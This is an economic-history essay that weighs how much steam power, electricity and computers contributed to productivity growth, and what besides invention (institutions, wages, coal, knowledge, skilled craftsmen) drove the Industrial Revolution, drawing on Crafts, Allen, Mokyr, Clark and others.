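Crafts's totals include everything that steam equipment earned, although without steam people would have invested in something else. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued in the 1960s that those investments would have earned a normal return, so only steam's contribution to productivity should count. By this method, steam's contribution to growth falls from 0.20 points to 0.04 in 1830–50 and from 0.41 to 0.21 in 1850–70. In *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2002) suspects that many economists would place the truth between the two methods' estimates.

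Fogel invented the social saving to test whether railroads were indispensable to American growth. He estimated how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by canal and wagon. His upper limit was 4.7% of national output, even before he allowed for 5,000 miles of extra canals that he thought would have been worth digging. American output per person has grown by an average of 2% a year, so 4.7% is a little over two years' growth. Albert Fishlow's estimate for the same railroads was about twice Fogel's.

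The answer depends heavily on what people would have used instead. If Americans had had only wagons, Fogel's figure would have been around a third of national income. Estimates for Mexico and Brazil, which had few canals, run from about 20% to 40%. A technology can be worth much more to a country that lacks older alternatives such as canals, which is one reason British figures are a poor guide to steam's effect elsewhere.

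Nick von Tunzelmann applied the method to British steam engines in 1978. He estimated that replacing every engine in use in 1800 with water or wind power would have cost only 0.2% of national income, about two months' growth at the time. Watt's improvements accounted for half of that. By comparison, Dan Bogart put the social saving from turnpikes, the toll roads of the period, at 1.65% or more of national income in 1815. Leunig warns against reading much into such comparisons because the two scholars used different dates and assumptions. He also expects that the social saving from steam grew a good deal after 1800.

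### Do cotton and iron change the answer?

Steam was one of several technologies transforming British industry. Crafts's 2002 paper estimates the joint contribution of the industries that modernized most: cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways. Output per worker in the whole economy grew by 0.78% a year between 1780 and 1860, and these industries contributed 0.46 percentage points of that. Of those 0.46 points, 0.34 came from productivity growth within the industries and 0.12 from capital deepening.

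Over the same eighty years, steam, including railways, contributed about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even if the group's 0.46 points include all of that, at least three quarters of the group's contribution came from something other than steam. In constant prices, the capital invested in cotton rose from £1.9 million to £46 million, and in iron from £1.1 million to £44 million. Railways, which did not exist in 1780, accounted for £253 million by 1860, more than half of the group's total.

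The evidence suggests that the cotton inventions did not depend on steam. Von Tunzelmann found that inventors developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, patented in the same year as Watt's engine, was called the water frame. Water remained cheaper than steam in most of the textile industry until the 1830s.

According to Crafts, output per worker grew almost 0.5 percentage points a year faster after 1780 than between 1700 and 1780. The modernizing industries contributed about that much, so he concludes that technology could account for the whole acceleration. The match is less close than it appears, because wool and shipping were old industries that probably contributed something before 1780 too, and only an increase in their contribution can explain faster growth. His newer output figures also put growth between 1780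 and 1860 at about 0.57% a year instead of 0.78%, which leaves less acceleration to explain.

Still, the group passes the accounting test much more easily than steam does. But it consists of many inventions, in industries with different machines and customers, and canals and sailing ships were not new. If a broad set of improvements explains the acceleration, that is evidence against crediting any one of them.

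### Did Crafts miss engines, or uses that only steam could serve?

Bottomley's main criticism is that the count of engines is too low. Much of the evidence comes from government factory inspectors, who covered only textile mills until 1860 and missed many workplaces even in their much broader survey of 1870. Bottomley rebuilt the record for Suffolk from newspapers, trade directories, tax records and engine makers' order books, and found about 5,200 horsepower in use in 1870, compared with 1,792 in the official return. Assuming that the official figures missed the same share of steam power in manufacturing across the country, Bottomley estimates that the United Kingdom had 3.3 million steam horsepower in 1870, 60% more than Kanefsky's figure.

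Suffolk may not be typical. In Lancashire, cotton mills used much of the power, and inspectors had been visiting them for decades. But Suffolk's silk mills came under the same rules, and inspectors recorded only 17 of the mills' 134 horsepower.

If Bottomley's total is right and the same share of engines was missing in 1850 and 1870, the contribution of stationary engines between 1850 and 1870 would rise from 0.12 points a year to about 0.19. If all the missing engines were new since 1850, it would rise to about 0.24. Steam as a whole would then have added about half a point a year at its peak. The correction is worthwhile, but it changes little for the period before 1830, when Suffolk had hardly any engines.

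Bottomley also objects that in some uses nothing could have replaced steam at a reasonable cost. London's four main sewage pumping stations together delivered 2,528 horsepower, whereas a good water wheel delivered about 40 and needed a steep drop in the river. In the market town of Bury St Edmunds, an engineer advised in 1858 that river power could not pump the town's water supply, even though the steam engine that did the job had only about 8 horsepower.

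This is a serious problem for von Tunzelmann, who assumed that water and wind could have replaced every steam engine. It matters less for Crafts, who compared new steam engines with older ones. But Crafts valued power at its cost, so his figures leave out part of the gain to a town that would have paid far more for clean water. Some of the gain was in health rather than output. Average life expectancy rose from 41 years in the 1840s to 50.5 in the 1900s, and research that Bottomley cites attributes up to 60% of the fall in urban death rates between 1861 and 1900 to spending on sanitation.

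### Gains in the rest of the economy

Crafts's figures also leave out spillovers, the gains that other businesses got from steam without paying for them. The best-known example is the Corliss engine, an American design with improved valves that delivered smoother power and used less fuel. Nathan Rosenberg and Manuel Trajtenberg argued that it let factories move away from rivers. Owners could build larger plants in cities, close to workers, suppliers and one another, which made all of them more productive. American data from 1899 are consistent with this. Machine production cut the time needed for a task by 85% compared with hand work. Powered machinery accounted for about a third of that gain, and steam had a much larger effect than water.

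Crafts replies that spillovers of this kind came too late to change his conclusion about the Industrial Revolution. The first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861. Before 1850, railways had little effect on where firms located, because Birmingham and Manchester had already grown up around canals. Including spillovers would therefore mainly raise steam's contribution after 1850, when it was already strongest.

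The accounts for the whole economy also limit how large the early spillovers could have been, since total productivity growth includes them. Total productivity grew 0.56% a year between 1780 and 1860, and the modernizing industries contributed 0.34 percentage points of that. The remaining 0.22 points include growth in farming and every other trade, as well as any spillovers that reached them. Antràs and Voth (2000) estimated productivity from wages, rents and profits instead of quantities and also found slow growth, close to zero between 1770 and 1800.

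Spillovers could matter much more for the later period. If they had been as large as steam's direct contribution, the total contribution would rise from 0.02 to only 0.04 points for 1800–30, but from 0.41 to 0.82 points for 1850–70, about 70% of the growth in output per worker. Paul David suggested that the full benefits of American railroads might have been ten times their social saving, because cheap transport let other industries produce on a larger scale. Leunig accepts the principle but notes that David gave no examples of such industries. In a later study of Britain in 1911, Crafts and Abay Mulatu found that cheaper transport had only a small effect on where firms located.

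### Did coal remove a limit on growth?

Wrigley (2010) makes a different case for steam in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from what grew on the land: wood for heat, and food and fodder for muscle. Wrigley notes in a VoxEU article that people and draught animals supplied about half of England's energy in Tudor times. Limited land therefore limited the energy available to each worker. Coal removed this limit for heat, and the steam engine removed it for motion by turning heat into mechanical power.

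Replacing the coal that Britain burned in 1800 would have taken 15 million acres of woodland, according to Times Higher Education's *Britons who saw coal fuel nation's rise and rise*. That is more than a quarter of the land in Great Britain, and people needed much of that land for food. An ordinary cost comparison understates how much Britain depended on coal because it uses the price of wood or fodder in an economy that already had coal. If everyone had tried to switch back, those prices would have soared. Hulten's theorem has the same problem, because an economy can depend heavily on something that makes up a small share of its spending.

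The timing of the change fits coal better than steam. Coal overtook firewood as a source of energy in England early in the seventeenth century (Soft Machines, *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*), and brewers and brickmakers were burning it for heat a century before Newcomen built a steam engine. Crafts does not discuss Wrigley's argument in his study of steam, but his horsepower figures suggest that steam did little to relieve the shortage of mechanical power across the economy before 1830, when water still supplied as much power as steam. Mining was an exception, because Newcomen's engines drained the pits that supplied the coal. Steam may therefore have supported growth more than its tiny share of output suggests.

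Wrigley's argument is also more about what allowed growth to continue than what made it speed up. Dutch growth was strong in the seventeenth century but had faltered by the eighteenth, and Wrigley thinks Britain avoided this because it had coal. If he is right, growth on the scale of the later nineteenth century would have been impossible without steam or some other way of getting motion from coal. But plentiful energy raises output only if people have machines to drive and goods worth making, and steam did not supply those by itself.

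## Did electricity or computers change the growth rate?

Electricity and computers each sped up American productivity growth, but only for about a decade. Over the past 150 years, American output per person has grown at a steady 2% a year, which doubles income every 35 years. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) plots this record on a scale where steady growth appears as a straight line, and a line with a slope of 2% fits very well. Growth was faster in some decades and slower in others, but income kept returning to the line, even after the Great Depression.

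The United States is a good place to look for the effect of new technologies because it was the leading economy for most of this period, so little of its growth was catch-up growth. The US record only starts around 1870, so it can't rule out that the inventions of the late nineteenth century raised growth from an earlier, lower rate. But electricity can't explain why growth was already near 2% before 1900, when hardly any factories used it.

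### Forty years from power station to productive factory

*The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the standard account of electricity's slow adoption. The first central power stations opened in 1881, but in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took about two more decades to pass 50%. Manufacturing productivity did not respond much until the early 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations opened.

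In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep the shafts short. When they first bought electric motors, most kept the shafts and belts and used one motor to turn a group of machines, so little changed. The large savings came when engineers gave every machine its own motor (unit drive). Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafting, so they could be lighter and have a single storey. Managers could place machines in the order of the work and repair one section without stopping the rest.

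Most of these savings required a new building, and it made no sense to scrap a steam or water-powered plant that still worked. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in industries that were expanding anyway, such as tobacco and transport equipment. Owners who added motors to old plants often kept the engines and belts as spare capacity. This increased their capital without increasing output to match, which lowered measured productivity. Architects and engineers also had to learn the new designs one site at a time. Electricity became much more attractive when its price fell after 1914–17.

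The eventual gain from electrification was large. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts 2001) quotes estimates that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.5% a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.3% in the 1920s. David and Gavin Wright found that productivity sped up most in the industries that adopted unit drive most widely. Based on their results, unit drive accounted for 2.4 percentage points of the 1920s growth rate. However, this is a comparison between industries, not an experiment. Industries with many new motors also had many new buildings, so other improvements that came with a new plant may explain some of the gain.

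### Electricity's contribution to growth

Manufacturing was about 30% of the American economy, so 2.4 points of growth there added about 0.7 points to overall growth. Crafts counts this as a spillover and adds it to the direct contribution of power stations, electrical machinery and motors, which was only about 0.3 points a year in the 1920s. The table compares the total with his figures for steam and information technology, which here includes computers, software and communication equipment.

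| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to growth (points a year) | Share of growth in output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Information technology, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Information technology, United States | 1991–95 | 0.79 | 55% |
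| Information technology, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

The comparison is rough. Crafts had no figures for the income earned by electrical equipment, so he used its share of all capital in 1925, which is too high for the earlier years. On the other hand, he assumed that electricity had no spillovers outside manufacturing, although offices may also have reorganized around it.

The measured contribution of computers is also higher because their price statistics are better. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that costs the same but runs twice as fast counts as a large price cut. Nobody has done this for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates, using British statistics that did not make the adjustment, that it adds almost 0.2 percentage points to the contribution of information technology. Without it, the contribution of computers in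 1974–90 would be about the same as that of electricity in 1899–1929, though still well above that of steam.

### The computer surge of the late 1990s

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel produced the most widely used growth accounts for information technology, and Crafts used a later version of their estimates in his 2003 study of steam. The next table rearranges those figures, in percentage points a year, to separate information technology from all other sources of growth in output per hour in American nonfarm businesses.

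| Source of growth | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Productivity growth in making it | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Information technology contributed 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–90 and 1.79 in 1996–2001, while the contribution of everything else hardly changed. In the accounting sense of "alone", information technology alone produced the whole acceleration. Steam never came close to this in Britain. The causal effect of information technology was probably a little smaller, because some companies may have bought computers in place of other equipment. The contribution of other kinds of capital fell from 0.36 points to 0.17 between the same two periods. If computers caused all of that decline, their net contribution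 to the acceleration was about 0.9 points instead of 1.1.

The surge then faded. Syverson (2026) puts growth in output per hour at nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only about 1.5% in the 2010s, close to the rate before the surge. Growth in total factor productivity in American business also slowed, from 1.1% a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6% afterwards, according to Jones. Robert Gordon had already suspected in 2000 that part of the surge was an ordinary boom, with companies investing in technology faster than they could sustain.

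Syverson estimates that past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Ten years of that leaves output per hour 10% to 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a substantial increase in the level of output, but the faster growth did not last. The effect on world growth was also smaller. If the United States produced a quarter of world output, a rise of 1.1 points there added less than 0.3 points to world growth.

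### Solow's remark

In 1987, well before the surge, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox. Yet in the table above, information technology already accounts for half of productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. Total growth was low because everything else contributed so little.

Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more of computers so soon. A new kind of equipment makes up a small share of the economy at first, so it adds little to growth however fast it improves. Between 1974 and 1990 the stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8% a year, but hardware earned only 1.0% of national income, so it added just 0.29 percentage points to annual growth. By the late 1990s the stock was growing by 35.9% a year and earning 1.8% of income, which added 0.65 points. Falling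 prices help keep the share small. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist (2026), says an ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. If spending on computers had risen in proportion to their power, it would have come to dominate the economy, but computing became so cheap that spending on it remained modest.

David thought that observers in 1990 were too early to judge the effect of computers. The first microprocessor was about 20 years old, as the first power stations had been in 1900. He also warned against relying too heavily on the parallel. Old factories eventually had to be replaced, but nothing forces managers to redesign a company's records and procedures, because these do not wear out.

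Solow's remark was more accurate about spillovers. Kevin Stiroh found no clear sign that industries which invested more in computers between 1974 and 1991 had faster growth in total factor productivity. The revised estimates in Crafts's 2003 study put productivity growth outside the production of information technology at 0.47 points a year in 1996–2001, hardly more than the average of the previous two decades. The data Crafts used in 2001 had suggested larger spillovers, with this growth rising from 0.51 points a year in 1974–95 to 1.13 in 1996–2000. Electricity's contribution in the 1920s came mainly from spillovers, so on this evidence the two surges were quite different.

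### Investment that the statistics miss

Official statistics may mistime the gains from a new technology. To use computers well, companies have to train workers, redesign procedures and reorganize departments. This work is an investment, since it costs money now and raises output later, but national accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary expense. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the resulting pattern of errors the productivity J-curve.

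Suppose a company has 100 workers who produce goods worth 100 a year, and it moves ten of them to planning a new way of working. Output of goods falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten workers have produced something of value, but statisticians don't count it as output, as they would a new office building. The next year all 100 workers return to production and use the new methods to produce 102. Measured productivity jumps by 13%. Most of this jump only reverses the earlier error, and the extra 2 may be no more than a normal return on an uncounted investment of 10. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later.

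In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that counting hidden investment related to computer hardware and software would raise the level of American total factor productivity by 15.9% at the end of 2017. Syverson adds that the understatement can last well over a decade. If the 15.9% had built up evenly over 20 years, true productivity growth would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year higher than the official figure. If it had built up over 40 years, the difference would have been less than 0.4 points a year.

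The correction is large enough to change how we interpret growth in a particular decade, and it could offset much of the slowdown since 2003, but it is too small to hide a large and lasting acceleration. If true growth in output per person had risen from 2% to 3% in 1975, income in 2017 would have been about 50% higher than measured. Hidden investment also can't raise growth indefinitely unless it absorbs a growing share of the economy's resources.

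Many people suspect that the statistics also miss the value of free services such as internet search. Jones replies by looking at manufacturing, where output is easiest to measure. If poor measurement had caused the slowdown, manufacturing should not have slowed, but its total factor productivity growth fell even more, from 1.6% a year before 2003 to 0.4% afterwards. This is good evidence that at least part of the slowdown was real, though it doesn't show how much free services are worth.

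Statistics also missed a good deal in earlier periods. Crafts (2010) discusses a 1996 review, led by Michael Boskin, which concluded that official figures had overstated inflation and so understated growth. David similarly argued that the accounts kept during electrification left out much of the value of new goods. An error that stays the same size makes growth look too low in every period, but it can't make an acceleration look like a steady 2%. The error would have to grow, by a full percentage point a year in the example above, and the evidence for an increase that large is weak.

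### Did new technologies add to the trend or maintain it?

The steady 2% could mean that most growth had other sources, and that electricity and computers each added a one-time gain on top. It could also mean that growth from older technologies kept running out and new ones replaced it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raises this second possibility, that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. Under both interpretations, each technology had a level effect compared with what would have happened without it. They differ on whether growth without it would have stayed near 2% or fallen.

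The American income record offers a partial test. If each technology had added 10% to 16% to an economy that would have grown at 2% anyway, income should have moved to a higher trend line each time and stayed there. Jones's single line fits the record too well for there to have been several large shifts like this. But the test is not very sensitive, because three gains of 13%, spread evenly over 150 years, would add only about 0.25 percentage points to average annual growth and would be hard to detect from a line fitted to the whole period.

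The end of the computer surge is weaker evidence for the first interpretation than it first appears. Productivity growth went back to about its 1974–95 rate, but information technology had supplied at least half of growth in those years too. Without it, output per hour would have grown by less than 0.7% a year, unless companies had found something else worth investing in.

Stronger evidence comes from the effort needed to keep growth steady. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

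growth rate = number of researchers × growth produced per researcher

The second factor is research productivity. If it were constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate. In the industries, products and companies that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of researchers rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher produces less than an eighteenth as much growth in chip density as then.

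The economy as a whole also needed increasing effort to sustain its growth. American investment in research, software and entertainment rose from around 1% of output in the 1930s to more than 6% in recent years. Jones roughly estimates that since the 1950s, more intensive research contributed 0.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in output per person, and better schooling another 0.5. These sources of growth were temporary, because a country can't keep raising the share of its people who do research or the number of years they spend in school. Growth in the number of American researchers also slowed after 2002, from 3.2% a year to 2.1%, around the time productivity growth fell.

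*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that research has become less productive. It finds that American companies now get more patents from a given amount of research than they used to, and that the link between a company's patenting and its productivity growth has stayed fairly steady over four decades. The part of companies' growth that patents do not explain has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since companies can divide one invention into several patents. But if patents had become less valuable, their link with productivity growth should have weakened.

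These findings count more against the explanation that ideas are harder to find than against the view that new technologies kept growth going. If growth from other sources was declining, invention had to supply a larger share of total growth to keep the rate steady. An invention as important as electricity could then leave the growth rate at 2%, because growth would have been lower without it. On balance the evidence favours this interpretation, though the reason for the decline is unsettled.

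## What besides inventions did the Industrial Revolution need?

By 1800 there were cotton-spinning factories in France, the German states, Russia, Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States, but machine production transformed Britain well before it transformed any of them, so something besides the inventions must have mattered. Historians have proposed secure property, overseas land, high wages combined with cheap coal, the growth of scientific knowledge, and an unusual supply of skilled craftsmen. Some of these are meant to explain why people in Britain invented machines, and others why the machines had such a large effect on output, so the explanations conflict less than they seem to.

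### Secure property and a stronger Parliament

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that people invest little if their ruler can take the proceeds. The early Stuart kings often did. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest, then refused to repay the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer change the terms of its loans without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to protect.

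Lenders responded quickly. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688, at most 3% of national output, to nearly £17 million in 1697, about 40%. Interest on long-term government loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders had probably come to trust the government, since it was borrowing far more and still paying a lower rate.

North and Weingast provide good evidence about government credit but not about growth. They admit that data on general economic activity are too sparse for a proper test, so they rely on signs that private lending also became cheaper and more common. Cox (2012) notes that access to credit changed sharply at the Glorious Revolution of 1688, but that many other things did not. Growth had also begun to rise before 1688.

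Wealthy English landowners had held fairly secure property for centuries before 1688. *How the Glorious Revolution crushed the NIMBYs* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the real obstacle was too many overlapping rights to the same land. Inheritance rules kept families from investing in their estates, farmland was split among many owners, and nobody took responsibility for the roads. After 1688, Parliament used its new power to untangle these rights. This explains how politics could have raised output better than an account based on secure property does. But moving land to better uses is a one-time gain, so on its own it would raise the level of output without permanently raising the growth rate.

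The Dutch case counts against both versions. Holland could borrow £5 million long term at 4% while the English Crown was paying between 6% and 30% for small short-term loans. Lenders trusted the Dutch government before they trusted England's, but the first industrial revolution did not happen in the Netherlands.

### Atlantic trade and overseas land

In *The Rise of Europe*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) try to explain why some countries developed stronger parliaments. They compare the five main Atlantic traders (Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain) with the rest of western Europe. Between 1500 and 1850, the share of people living in towns rose from 10.1% to 24.5% in the trading countries, but only from 11.4% to 17% in the others.

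The profits from Atlantic trade were too small to have paid for much of Europe's growth directly, so Acemoglu and colleagues propose an indirect effect. Where the monarchy was already fairly weak, as in Britain and the Netherlands, trade made independent merchants rich enough to demand protection for their property. In Spain and Portugal, the Crown controlled the trade and took much of the profit, so merchants gained little power. This contrast fits the theory, but the evidence comes from a handful of countries, and Dutch growth later faded.

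In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz gives colonies a more direct role, arguing that England and the Yangzi delta, one of the richest parts of China, were both running short of land in the eighteenth century. England escaped because it had coal close to its industries and could import cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, where enslaved people produced much of the cotton and sugar. Pomeranz estimates that replacing the American cotton Britain used in 1830 with wool would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, roughly 40% of the land in Great Britain.

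This figure shows how much land a large textile industry needed, but not that the land made the industry grow. Britain imported so much cotton because it had machines that could spin it. Spain and Portugal had huge American colonies much earlier but did not industrialize first. Overseas land therefore better explains how British industry could become so large than why anyone invented its machines.

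### High wages and cheap coal

Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, asks why the famous breakthroughs in cotton, iron and steam happened in Britain. He argues that labour-saving machines, which replace workers with equipment and fuel, are profitable only where workers are expensive compared with both, as they were in Britain. Suppose a machine costs £8 a year to own and run, and saves half of one worker's time. If workers cost £20 a year, it saves £10 in wages and is worth buying. If they cost £12, it saves only £6, so there is little reason to invent it.

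In Allen's data, wages in early eighteenth-century England were unusually high compared with the price of energy, especially in the coal counties. The Roots of Progress, a blog that summarizes his book, gives the example of the Newcomen engine, which was profitable only where fuel was very cheap. Allen's theory can also help explain the timing of the inventions. Allen (2013) calculates in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution* that a rise in women's wages around 1700 made spinning machinery much more profitable.

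Other historians dispute the wage evidence. Humphries and Schneider (2020), in *Losing the thread*, defend their long-run record of British hand spinners' earnings, the first of its kind. Their *Wages at the wheel* finds that spinners earned little even compared with other women, and that their pay did not change in a way that could explain the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once. Stephenson (2018), in *Mistaken wages*, argues that the London day rates Allen uses were not what workers earned.

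Allen replies that Humphries and Schneider relied too much on part-time and less capable spinners. He also links the development of the power loom to the wages of handloom weavers relative to the cost of machinery. The dispute over spinning remains open. His theory is more convincing for the Newcomen engine, where cheap coal matters more than the exact level of wages.

### Useful knowledge

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, asks why earlier bursts of invention faded but the Industrial Revolution did not. He distinguishes two kinds of useful knowledge: propositional knowledge, about why things work, and prescriptive knowledge, about how to make them work (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025). People who know only that a technique works can improve it by trial and error but have little idea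 what to try next.

*The Past and the Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2017) describes the world before 1750 as one of "engineering without mechanics, iron-making without metallurgy". According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), practical and scientific knowledge began to reinforce each other when scientists insisted on precise measurement, controlled experiments and reproducible results. Water power, one of Mokyr's examples, improved slowly for almost two thousand years and then rapidly in the eighteenth century, when engineers began to use systematic experiments and mathematics.

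Mokyr's theory is mainly about why growth continued. Before 1750, he argues, most growth came from trade, specialization and better markets. Such growth slows down as people use up the best opportunities, and a war or a greedy ruler can reverse it. Only continued improvement in techniques can sustain growth. If this is right, better institutions could have made Britain richer without inventions, but could not have kept it growing for two centuries.

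Science is a poor explanation for the cotton machines, as Mokyr accepts. The historian Donald Cardwell thought nothing in them would have puzzled Archimedes. George Stephenson, the railway pioneer, and Richard Trevithick, who developed high-pressure steam engines, had little or no formal training. A scientific culture that many countries shared also can't by itself explain why Britain was first. France had excellent scientists too, and its scientific engineers were well ahead of Britain's.

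### Skilled craftsmen

Mokyr attributes the Industrial Revolution partly to Britain's better craftsmen. A competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, but Arkwright's water frame needed rollers, spindles and gears that fitted together precisely, and mill owners hired watchmakers to make them. Watt complained that the main obstacle to building steam engines was always the smiths' work. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* (2011), Meisenzahl and Mokyr study 759 mechanics and engineers and argue that people like them supplied the many small improvements that made major inventions profitable. Mokyr credits the apprenticeship system with training them.

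In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) tested this explanation against several others by trying to predict the share of men who worked in textiles in 41 English counties in 1831. To measure earlier skills, they used the 1851 census to count how many men over sixty born in each county were mechanics or toolmakers, since most of these men would have trained in the 1790s.

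These skills, together with farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets, explain about 70% of the variation in textile employment between counties. A county with 1% more skilled men had about 2% more of its men in textiles, while one with 1% higher wages had about 6% fewer. Gloucestershire, for example, dominated English wool in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics, and it lost the industry to West Yorkshire, which had many. Distance to coal, literacy, the number of local banks and the number of lawyers (a rough measure of secure property) explained little more.

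Britain already had factories by the 1790s, so the mills could have attracted or trained the mechanics. Kelly and colleagues therefore also predicted each county's skills from the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which were lower where many masters competed for apprentices. The results were similar. They also found that skills did not predict where traditional trades such as shoemaking were located, which makes it less likely that skilled counties just had more industry of every kind.

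This comparison is strong evidence about where mills succeeded within England, though 41 counties is a small sample. It is much weaker evidence about why England was ahead of France or China, because all the counties had the same Parliament, laws and scientific culture. It also doesn't refute Allen, because wages in the north, though low for England, could still have been high by world standards. Although distance to coal didn't predict textile employment, Kelly and colleagues think coal was essential because its cheap heat had supported metalworking trades for centuries. They explicitly reject the conclusion that low wages and mechanical skill caused the Industrial Revolution.

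### Why invention was not enough

Some inventions had almost no effect because nobody developed them. Around 1750 the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson built a lathe with a sliding tool holder, which made it possible to cut metal accurately. British and American engineers reached the same design about forty years later. It became a vital tool of British industry, but nobody in France had developed Vaucanson's version, probably because France lacked a machine industry rather than ideas.

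Even in Britain, steam power was unreliable before 1790. Boulton and Watt, the firm that made Watt's engines, could not find enough skilled men and kept losing them to other employers. Its engines arrived late and often broke down, and the firm offered no help after the sale.

Inventions also needed customers, because a machine that does the work of ten spinners is of little use in a district that can sell only a little more yarn. Between 1760 and 1830 England added 2,600 miles of canals to its 1,400 miles of navigable rivers, and better roads cut the cost of road freight by about 40% between 1750 and 1820. Northern counties with poor soil could then buy food from elsewhere and specialize in manufacturing.

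The high wages Allen emphasizes and the science Mokyr emphasizes mainly explain why people invented things, while craftsmen, transport, credit and overseas land help explain how those inventions affected growth. Growth accounting can't separate the contribution of the inventions from that of the conditions that made them useful. If a spinning machine and the mechanics who maintain it can only raise output together, there is no meaningful way to divide the extra output between them.

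### The same machines in different countries

We can test whether a technology is sufficient by comparing countries that used the same machines. *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark 1987) does this for cotton mills around 1910. The equipment was fairly standard by then, and many countries bought it from Britain. The table shows weekly wages and the number of machines per worker, with spindles converted into equivalent looms. The last column shows how much a mill paid in wages to tend the number of machines that one English worker tended.

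| Country or region | Weekly wage | Machines per worker | Cost of one English worker's output of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | $6.04 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | $5.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | $6.06 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | $3.08 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | $3.18 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | $2.30 |

Chinese workers earned about a ninth of the English wage, but a mill in China needed about four times as many of them, so its labour still cost nearly half as much as in England. Clark calculates that if Chinese workers had tended as many machines as English workers did, a mill in China would have earned a profit of 22% a year at prices that gave English mills 8%. This difference in efficiency helps explain why Britain still had 81% of the world's net exports of cotton yarn and cloth in 1911, despite paying higher wages than almost all its competitors.

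Mills in low-wage countries hired more workers per machine, but their machines generally produced no more per hour. The extra hiring might have been sensible where labour was cheap if it had raised each machine's output. Clark estimates that inexperience could explain at most 8% of the gap between China and New England. The workers' abilities don't seem to explain it either. Immigrants from Poland, Portugal, Greece and Italy made up more than a quarter of the workforce in the northern American mills, which were the most efficient in the world. Yet mills in their home countries needed three to six times as many workers per machine.

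Machines per worker differed sixfold between New England and China in an industry where the technology was much the same. Clark concludes that something in the local environment, probably culture, limited what workers did. He inferred this by ruling out other explanations rather than by measuring culture, so it is less certain than the sixfold difference. Some Indian workers in the 1920s refused to tend more machines because so many other men needed jobs, which suggests that unemployment mattered too.

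Machines brought growth to the cotton industries of China and India. China's grew by 10% a year between 1895 and 1915, and India's by 5.1% a year in the two decades before 1910. But both industries were small, and neither country's economy took off. Many poor countries have had access to engines, electricity and computers for decades, and their economies haven't taken off either. South Korea became rich after the Korean War while North Korea remained poor. North Korea kept out much foreign technology, but for political reasons, so the contrast is still evidence that the existence of a technology does not guarantee growth.

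### Song China and the Dutch Republic

China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) was probably the most technically advanced society of its time. It had printed books, the magnetic compass and an iron industry that burned coal. Mokyr notes that its economy grew considerably but that its wealth attracted invaders. The Jurchen conquered the north in the 1120s and the Mongols took the rest in the 1270s. We can't know how long growth would have lasted without the invasions. But growth did not take off in the eighteenth century either, when China was stable again and still had these techniques.

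The Dutch Republic had excellent ships, windmills and waterways, and an unusually large share of its people worked in trade and industry. Its golden age ended around 1680, and more than a century of relative stagnation followed, according to Works in Progress. Mokyr blames war debts, trade barriers in larger countries and domestic interest groups that used political influence to protect their incomes. Wrigley, as discussed above, blames a lack of coal. All of these explanations imply that advanced techniques were not enough on their own.

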